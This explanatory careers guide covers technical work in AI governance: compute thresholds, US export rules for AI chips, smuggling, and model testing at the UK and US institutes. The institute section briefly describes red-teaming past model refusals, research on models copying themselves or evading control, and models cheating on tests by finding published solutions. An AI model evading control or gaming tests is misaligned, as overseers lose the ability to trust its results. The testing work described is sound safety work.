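# Careers in AI Governance and Compute Policy for Engineers and Technical Researchers

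## What technical people do in AI governance, and how the field grew

AI governance is the work of making, carrying out and enforcing decisions about how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Lawyers, economists and political scientists do much of it. Governments, research institutes and AI companies employ engineers and technical researchers for the part that depends on how chips, software and AI models behave in practice.

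One typical task is deciding which computer chips an export rule should cover. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced chips used to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. The officials who drafted the rule had to define those chips by measurable properties. Nvidia's A800 fell within the limits but could still perform complex AI tasks, and it was a top seller in China until officials tightened the rule a year later. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) uses the A800 as an example of a loophole in a rule's technical specifications. Closing it requires someone who knows how much a chip's speed, memory and links to other chips each matter for AI work, and what a buyer loses by connecting many weak chips instead of a few strong ones.

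### Why regulators turned to computing power

People in the field use "compute" to mean the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and the chips and data centres that supply it. They count it in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second perform about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP as a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Compute governance means regulating AI through the supply, ownership or use of compute.

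Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for governing compute in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They find compute easier to govern than the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. An inspector can count chips and look up their performance, but nobody has a good unit for measuring talent. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of power, and only around 140 data centres of 100 megawatts or more existed in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can also stop others from using it, whereas a published algorithm is easy to copy and share. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method.

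Few firms make AI hardware, and that has changed little since 2024. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to make them. Three companies make most of the fast memory the chips use. Nvidia accounts for about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and for over 66% of the computing capacity in use.

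Sastry and colleagues see three uses for this leverage. Governments could find out who is building what, for instance through a chip registry or by requiring cloud providers to report large training runs. They could steer computing power towards projects they favour. They could also enforce rules through the hardware, with chips that can connect to only a limited number of others. The 19 co-authors, some of whom were then at OpenAI, disagree considerably about which of these measures are desirable.

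All of this works much better on training than on later use. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but can then run on only a few. A regulator who waits until people are using a model has far more machines to watch, and may also be looking for stolen copies.

### What wears the lever down

A fixed budget buys a more capable model every year, for two reasons that affect a threshold in opposite ways.

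Epoch AI estimates that the average performance bought per dollar spent on AI chips rose about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, the hardware cost of a given training run falls tenfold in a little under six years. More developers can then afford to cross a fixed compute threshold, so a rule meant for a few very large companies gradually covers smaller ones.

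Better software lets developers stay under the threshold instead. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, the researcher Anson Ho guesses that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. If a model needs 10^26 FLOP today, ten times the EU figure, then at Ho's central guess another developer could match it with 10^25 FLOP a year from now. That would take more than three years at the slow end of the range and about seven months at the fast end. Governments could prepare for any one of these timelines, but the uncertainty about which to expect makes planning hard.

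The range is so wide because the data are poor. One common method is to pick a level of capability, find successive models that reached it, and measure how fast their training compute fell. Companies often do not disclose training compute, and benchmarks stop being informative within a few years, so many of these trend lines are based on only a few data points. Across the published estimates that Ho collected, the error bars run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Ho also reports a criticism of one of his own papers, that the true rate could be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

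It is also unclear who benefits most from better algorithms. Ho discusses experiments in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at a scale of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If gains keep growing with scale, the companies with the most chips benefit most, and a small developer below the threshold catches up more slowly than the headline rate implies. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below the scale of a frontier model, so they justify only some caution about the tenfold figure.

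Other criticisms concern the use of training compute as a measure. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing threshold rules and finds that none attaches a duty to inference, the running of a model after training. Yet letting a model work longer on a problem can make it more capable. The paper also lists four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capabilities below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute than usual on inference. Sara Hooker, whose critique *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that if each further increase in compute yields less capability, actors with little compute end up close behind the leaders,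 and restricting total compute may not keep powerful models scarce.

Smugglers also evade physical controls. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese AI compute. Sastry and colleagues warn that effective control would carry its own dangers, since it could threaten personal privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power in whoever runs the system. They recommend excluding small-scale computing entirely.

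Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, accepts most of the points about erosion and concludes that governments should act quickly. New chips still come from a few factories, so tracking them is feasible now, but chips already sold are harder to find, and better algorithms are almost impossible to take back. Barnett wants governments to keep the option of halting frontier development, a more drastic aim than that of most compute policy, and concedes that the approach would probably fail if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. *Beyond Training* argues more modestly that thresholds are a useful first screen for models that deserve a closer look, and the evidence fits this role best. Regulators can easily use training compute to identify the few developers to examine, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous any one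 model is. Even when it is used only for screening, people need to keep re-measuring it.

### The three functions of technical work

Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues gave the broadest description of this kind of work. They define technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI, and divide its contributions into three functions.

Technical work can identify where governments need to step in. For example, someone who follows progress in AI video generation can predict how convincing fakes will become and warn a ministry before they spread. Researchers do this work by testing new models or tracking trends, at a government institute or a group such as Epoch AI.

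Technical work can help policymakers decide whether developers should register their models or disclose facts about them, and whether to check compliance before release or punish failures afterwards. The better choice can depend on technical details. A think-tank analyst with a hardware background might calculate how well a cluster of permitted chips substitutes for banned ones, and at what extra cost, before an export office sets a limit.

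Technical work can also improve governance options by building means of enforcement that do not exist yet. A security engineer might design an enclosure that shows when someone has tampered with a chip. Reuel and colleagues explain that this is especially difficult for AI hardware because the chips need heavy cooling and very fast connections to neighbouring chips, both of which have to pass through the enclosure.

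The first wave of AI rules exposed the shortage of such tools. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared legal texts from the EU, the United States and China with the state of research. Both the EU's AI Act and President Biden's October 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to notify the government about their largest models. Neither the EU nor the United States had a way to verify whether someone was training a large model, so both relied on developers to come forward.

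*Open Problems* also sorts about three dozen problem areas by the skills they require. A selection gives an idea of the range of specialists the field could use.

| Background | Examples of problems |
|---|---|
| Hardware engineering | Defining the chips a rule should cover; verifying where chips are; resisting tampering |
| Cybersecurity | Verifying what chips compute; protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft |
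| Cryptography | Letting outsiders examine a dataset without exposing private data; sharing control of one model among several parties |
| Applied machine learning | Making model evaluations reliable; giving outside testers access to models |
| Software engineering | Finding harmful or copyrighted material in training data; making evaluations cheaper |
| Mathematics and statistics | Forecasting AI development; measuring the effects of AI systems in use |

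Reuel and colleagues take no position on whether governments should adopt any of these tools. Many remain hypothetical, and some could be misused. For example, a chip feature that reveals secret training runs could also help a state watch people who use the same hardware legitimately.

Tools are of little use to an agency whose staff cannot judge the results. Reuel, Soder and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 crashes, where engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand the risks of the flight-control software implicated in the crashes. The agency therefore misclassified the software as low-risk and did not scrutinize it more closely. An AI regulator that sorts systems into risk classes can make the same mistake. It can hire outside auditors or rely on standards bodies, but there were few auditors in 2024, and standards bodies draw most of their experts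 from the industry whose obligations they help write.

### How it differs from alignment research and compliance

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend, while people in technical governance usually work instead on what others can know about those systems or require of them. For example, an alignment researcher might train a model to refuse to help build a weapon, and a governance researcher might design the test a government uses to check whether the model refuses reliably. The two fields overlap in model evaluation (testing what a model can do or how it behaves), since both need good tests and people move between them.

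Corporate compliance staff work out how one company can meet rules that already exist. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes an AI governance officer at a start-up who had been translating the EU AI Act's legal requirements into technical language alone, while colleagues were under pressure to launch a product. The colleagues joined in at a 90-minute workshop and found that existing engineering practice met some of the requirements. Afterwards, the officer still had final responsibility and no extra capacity. Governance researchers do some of the same translating, but for a whole industry, and often before the rule is final, when they can still object that it will not work.

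### From university centres to government offices

Most of the institutions that employ these people are less than ten years old.

| Year | Foundings and other milestones |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Cambridge |
| 2018 | Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Oxford; Ada Lovelace Institute, London |
| 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University; Centre for Long-Term Resilience, London |
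| 2022 | Epoch AI; first broad US export controls on AI chips |
| 2023 | METR and Apollo Research, which test models from outside the companies; UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute); US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) |
| 2024 | European AI Office; MIRI's turn from technical research to governance |
| 2025 | First workshop on technical AI governance at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) |
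| 2026 | Second ICML workshop, in Seoul |

Universities and think tanks were the first to work on AI governance, when there was little AI law to implement. Government bodies followed after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which made AI a concern for ordinary politicians. By then, several people who had written about compute in the early years were the obvious people to consult. Lennart Heim of GovAI, for example, co-authored both *Computing Power* and *Open Problems*.

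The field is still young as an academic speciality. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei justified the 2026 meeting by saying that researchers lacked a consistent venue of their own. MIRI's governance team alone had six papers there. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), one examines how much compute rules are threatened by training that is distributed across many sites, and another deals with restrictions on AI research itself.

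### How many people do this work

Nobody has a reliable figure for the number of engineers in AI governance. The closest available is a September 2025 count of staff at AI safety organisations, which found about 1,100 full-time equivalents. About 600 of them did technical safety research, and the other 500, at 49 organisations, worked on policy, governance or advocacy. The same compiler estimated a total of 400 for 2022, including 100 in non-technical work.

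The compiler searched the web, partly with an AI research tool, for organisations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it, then used team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications to guess how many staff at each one worked on the subject. The count covers people at recognisable AI safety organisations, and readers quickly pointed out who was missing.

The count covers little of government. It includes the European AI Office, the British institute and the American centre, but not the US officials who write and enforce chip export rules. In universities, it includes named groups but leaves out researchers who do similar work under another label. A member of one Berkeley centre said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. The first published version listed ten governance staff each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had no governance entry for Anthropic. Many Chinese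 groups were also missing. Other errors made the total too high, since one organisation appeared twice and a Cambridge centre was listed with 25 staff, of whom perhaps a quarter worked on the risks in question. The omissions probably outweigh these errors. One reader noticed that the compiler had revised the figures for past years upwards since 2022, and suggested that the current total could therefore be 50% to 100% too low.

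The count's split between technical and non-technical people is a larger problem for an engineer trying to estimate the size of this job market. The technical half consists mainly of researchers who study or improve AI models, but it also includes 100 people who evaluate models at the British institute, METR and Apollo Research, and whose results feed directly into governance. Epoch AI's 20 forecasters are in the non-technical half, although their work is thoroughly quantitative. Counting the technical people working in governance would mean going through both lists by hand.

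Two smaller indicators at least confirm that the field grew. In 2022 an expert in the field estimated that roughly 8 to 15 full-time equivalents were doing technical governance work focused on large-scale AI risks. The number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025. If the two halves of the head count had kept growing at the yearly rates its compiler fitted, 21% for the technical side and about 30% for the other, the total would have been near 1,400 in September 2026. That figure is extrapolated from a rough estimate, and hiring at a few large employers could easily make it inaccurate.

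## Writing and enforcing export rules for AI chips

Officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, write and enforce the export rules that determine who can buy the best AI chips. The head count of AI safety organisations does not include them. BIS keeps a list of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and exporters need a licence to send a listed item to certain countries. It added advanced AI chips to the list in October 2022.

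To write a chip rule, officials choose a property that predicts how useful a chip is for AI and that a manufacturer can calculate from the design, then set a threshold for it. Companies compare their products with the threshold and apply for licences where they need them. BIS reviews the applications together with other departments. BIS agents also investigate diversion, in which chips end up with someone other than the approved buyer. Officials have to keep revising the rule because chip designers look for profitable products just under the threshold.

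### The 2022 definition and the A800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can restrict particular companies' exports before it issues a general rule. In late August 2022 it sent notices to Nvidia and AMD limiting their exports, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's alert *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). The general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), followed on 7 October. Half of it dealt with advanced chips and supercomputers, and the other half with chip-manufacturing equipment.

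Under the 2022 definition, a chip needed a licence only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). Chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so a chip with slow links should be much less useful for training.

Nvidia's A100 exceeded the export rule's limits on both processing performance and data transfer rate. For the Chinese market, Nvidia made the A800, which was as fast a processor but transferred data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It did much the same with the newer H100, which became the H800. Chinese developers lost fairly little, because engineers can hide part of the delay by having chips calculate while data is on its way. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in its revised rule, *Implementation of Additional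 Export Controls* (2023), that some chips outside the old definition could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it.

Companies also told BIS that they could calculate the processing score in several ways, and BIS agreed that its technical notes did not make clear which was right. One commenter complained that only a small group of experts in both export law and semiconductors could fully understand the rule. BIS denied this but simplified the calculation.

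Other commenters wanted more consultation before publication. BIS replied that it had consulted its technical advisory committees, through which industry experts advise it, and that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts and manufacturing equipment. The hurry is understandable, but the A800 then stayed on sale for about a year.

### How the 2023 metric works

The revised rule dropped the transfer-rate test and defined the score, total processing performance (TPP), more precisely. TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. TPP measures the speed of one chip, while a compute threshold in FLOP applies to a whole training run.

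The A100 can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800. It is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but the score is the same, since 624 × 8 is also 4,992. Multiplying by bit length therefore stops a manufacturer from lowering the score by reporting a different kind of arithmetic. If the results differ, the highest one counts. The A800 has the same processor and the same score, so the new definition covered it too.

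A buyer might still replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. To prevent this, BIS added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. If Nvidia had divided the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 and the same density. The rule would still cover them, because it applies to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Dividing the design into four would reduce each chip's TPP to 1,248, below any limit in the rule, but the buyer would have to house and connect four times as many chips.

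BIS created a second tier for weaker chips that a well-funded developer could still use to train large models. It covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Some exports in this tier need only advance notice to BIS.

After the revision, Nvidia designed the H20 for China. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Its silicon measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2. The H20 therefore falls outside both tiers.

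| Chip | TPP | Performance density | October 2022 definition | October 2023 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 6.0 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 6.0 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 2.9 | Not covered | Not covered |
| H200 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 19.4 | Covered | Covered |

The density limit made compliance expensive. A chip with the H20's TPP needs at least 740 square millimetres of silicon to keep its performance density below 3.2, while the H200 has nearly seven times the TPP on 814 square millimetres. But TPP and density both ignore memory. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes a second from its memory, somewhat more than the H100, and memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate text with a trained model. The H20 was therefore a good chip for inference, although the officials had aimed the limits at training.

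Any such metric also catches some products that nobody was worried about. The 2023 rule exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres, but only if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, has a TPP of about 5,285, so it did not qualify, and Nvidia soon released a slightly slower version for China.

### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 officials wrote to Nvidia directly, as they had in August 2022, to say that it needed a licence for the H20. They relented that summer, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. President Trump later went further, saying after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that approved Chinese customers could buy the much faster H200 (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

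The rule that put this into effect appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such applications, but now began to judge them case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, a property the 2023 metric left out. The rule gives AMD's MI325X as an example of an eligible chip. Its TPP is about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the limit to fit existing products. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, is far over the limit.

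The other conditions show what licensing staff now have to check. Exports of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and they may not delay any American order. The buyer must screen customers who use the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance, memory and links. This testing creates technical work outside government, though perhaps not much, since BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year.

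Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that H200 deliveries to China were still negligible in July. By August, China had let the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent receive their first chips, but most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

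### Rented chips and AI models

For years, a Chinese company could rent computing power instead of importing chips. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network did not count as an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The administration acted by regulation in November, before the bill had become law.

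An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP in total to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is about 758 H200s, at 15,824 TPP each. Exporters also need new licences for advanced AI chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. BIS issued the 132-page document as an "interim final rule", which allowed it to skip most of the usual consultation (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the new licences.

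The November rule also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation from January 2025 that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

In 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted exports of two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Officials can't use TPP for a decision like this, because they have to judge what a particular model can do. The department's specialists in assessing model capabilities work at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

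### Smuggling and enforcement

Licensing affects only the exporters who apply. Epoch AI's median estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, more than six times the H200 allowance of either ByteDance or Tencent. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, so the comparison is fair, but the top of Epoch AI's range is over five times the bottom. In an earlier report published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The two estimates cover different periods and count chips differently, so they can't be used to check each other. Both indicate substantial smuggling, but neither is precise enough to show whether enforcement is improving from year to year.

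The largest known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that sells computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026). A month later Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police. The Justice Department now leads a criminal inquiry.

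On such a visit, somebody has to be able to tell whether the servers in the racks are the ones on the invoice. Senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track AI chips, which could reduce its reliance on inspections.

Politics can also slow a case. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to protect relations with China.

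Companies are having to do more of the checking themselves. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that penalties for violations are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) likewise describes a Commerce Department that stresses enforcement and talks less with industry. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it was expanding its export-control and national security programmes (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). An engineer who wants to work on chip diversion may therefore find as many openings at manufacturers and data-centre operators as in government.

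### Do the controls help China's chip industry?

Critics argue that the controls speed up the growth of the Chinese chip industry they are meant to slow. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy from domestic makers such as Huawei, which then have more money for research and more programmers writing software for their chips. Some people in American industry warned of this early on. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's prediction that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by the 2022 rule. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). James reports that domestic chips had taken over the Chinese market by August 2026.

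Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. It set up a national investment fund for semiconductors in 2014, eight years before the controls. When the United States finally allowed H200 sales, China refused most of the deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. The controls on manufacturing equipment also make it harder for Chinese factories to meet that demand. But Chinese developers still want American hardware. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips.

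The refusals are good evidence that selling more chips now would not make China dependent on Nvidia again. They are weaker evidence about the original decision, because by 2026 the United States had cut off China's supply several times and Beijing had good reason to distrust a new offer. The controls may well have sped up China's chip industry while leaving its AI developers short of good chips. Weighing these effects requires knowing how many chips Chinese factories can make and how good they are, and estimating this is one of the more useful things a semiconductor engineer can work on.

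### Working at BIS

A Regulatory Policy team within BIS writes the rules, according to ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* (2022). The team depends on technical colleagues. The 2023 chip rule listed the head of the Information Technology Controls Division as the contact for questions, and the January 2026 rule listed a separate contact for technical questions about electronics. A chip engineer could help set thresholds, assess licence applications or support investigations.

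Staff are employed on ordinary federal civil service terms, most of them on the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades. In the Washington area, grade 13, a common level for an experienced specialist, starts at a little over $120,000, far less than a good chip designer can earn in industry. Applicants normally have to be US citizens, and anyone who handles classified intelligence needs a security clearance.

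The agency is small for what it regulates. In March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had given the agency, or 10.5% of its budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. That implies an annual budget of about $190 million. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to October 2026 were more than twelve times that budget.

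Engineers who do not want a government job can advise BIS through its technical advisory committees. BIS worked extensively with these committees on the 2023 metric. A bipartisan Senate bill to reform BIS licensing also provides for such committees (Bennet, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*).

Staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) have much more influence over how a rule defines a chip than over who may buy it. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the agency, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Even the drafting can happen outside the agency. The BIS announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the text as "written by and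 at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

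## Testing AI models inside government: the British and American institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) employ engineers and scientists to test AI models, often before a company releases them. Export officials can work out a chip's TPP from its design, but it takes testing to find out how much a model would help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. Companies take part voluntarily, and neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model. The results make a difference only if the company or somebody else in government acts on them.

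### How AISI grew

The British government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in mid-2023 and turned it into an institute that November, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In its first 11 weeks, the taskforce recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge and formed an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, according to UK AISI's progress reports. Between October 2023 and February 2024 it hired 23 more researchers and began testing models before their release. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to many of the companies whose models it tests. Two years later it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to UK AISI's *About* page.

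Many of the British institute's leaders came from AI companies or the security services. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer and an AI adviser to the prime minister, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

AISI's cyber researchers measure how much a model can help with an attack, and other testers examine its knowledge of chemistry and biology. A safeguards group looks for ways around a model's protections against misuse. Autonomy researchers study whether a model could carry out AI research alone, copy itself to another machine or evade control. AISI also works on alignment, on control (overseeing a model that may not behave as intended), on AI's influence over people's opinions, and on how society can cope as AI spreads through critical sectors. It has more than £15 million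 for grants to outside researchers.

### What an engineer does in a pre-release test

The company first gives the institute access to the unreleased model. To test the model's hacking ability, an engineer might set up an isolated computer with a known security flaw, hide a short piece of text on it, give the model a command line, and instruct it to find the text. AISI wrote software called Inspect to run its tests and released it as open source in April 2024. Inspect passes the model's commands to the isolated computer, returns the output so the model can plan its next step, and scores the result.

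A low score on a hacking test may mean the model is bad at hacking, or only that the testers gave it poor tools. So engineers also work on the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. In November 2024, AISI offered outsiders a bounty for better scaffolds and new tests.

High scores can also mislead. A model may find the published solution to a challenge online instead of working it out, so testers read the transcripts to see how it succeeded. CAISI's research blog has an article on this kind of cheating. The blog is on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency. Some answers can't be checked against a hidden text. If a test asks for a laboratory procedure, a biologist has to grade the answer, or another model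 grades it and staff check a sample of the marks.

Testers then have to decide how much they can conclude from a score. If a model solves 18 of 40 hacking challenges, its success rate is 45%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 60%. An earlier model that solved 14 may have been just as good. This calculation treats the 40 challenges as a random sample of all those a hacker might face. Testers who care only about those 40 can run each of them many times and get a much more precise figure, but they learn less about hacking in general. NIST's publication AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model when they analyse results.

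To test a model's safeguards, engineers try to get past its refusals, by hand or with software that generates many prompts. They tell the developer which attempts worked, and the developer can try to fix the weaknesses before release.

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together. They published joint pre-release evaluations of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 that December.

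### Hiring, pay and vetting at AISI

Applicants for technical posts at UK AISI send a CV and a short statement, then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test. According to the institute's *Careers* page, two to four interviews follow, including a conversation with its leaders. Candidates do not have to answer in the rigid formats common in civil service interviews.

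UK AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an August 2026 advertisement for researchers who study how to control AI agents, states that most salary offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000.

| Level | Salary | Base salary | Technical allowance | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £13,700 |
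| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £21,600 |

The technical allowance is ordinary pay, but it does not count towards staff pensions. AISI contributes 28.97% of base salary only, which is about £17,900 a year for someone on £110,000 at level 5. If the same rate applied to the whole salary, the contribution would be about £31,900. Promotion from level 6 to level 7 adds nothing to the pension.

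AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and will sponsor their visas. Applicants for other posts must meet civil service rules, for instance by having Commonwealth citizenship or settled status. Security vetting is harder for newcomers to the UK. Everybody needs a criminal record check and a baseline clearance, and AISI strongly prefers people who are also eligible for a Counter Terrorist Check, according to its August advertisement. That check and the next level, Security Clearance, usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, the highest of these clearances, usually requires ten. An engineer who moves to London for the job may therefore be able to start on some projects but not on others, and may want to ask about this before accepting an offer.

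In November 2026 AISI's careers page listed no open technical research roles, and the only engineering post was in the team that looks after the institute's own workplace technology. The August advertisement was for people with ideas about agents more than a year in the future, not for a specific vacancy. AISI said it would contact them if a suitable role came up at the institute or in a related government team.

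The careers page also lists Geoffrey Irving as the former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as the former research director. Chris Summerfield had already replaced Gal by June, but AISI still listed Irving as chief scientist then, so Irving stepped down within the following five months. AISI does not explain on the page why he did so or why it has no research vacancies. The two may be unrelated, since vacancy lists are often empty between hiring rounds and AISI says it has long-term funding commitments.

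### From the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in 2023. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. NIST announced his appointment in 2024 in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

In June 2025, President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He said CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models and oppose foreign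 rules that burden American companies. CAISI still tests companies' models under voluntary agreements, as the institute did before. Much of its published work now covers Chinese models, including several from DeepSeek.

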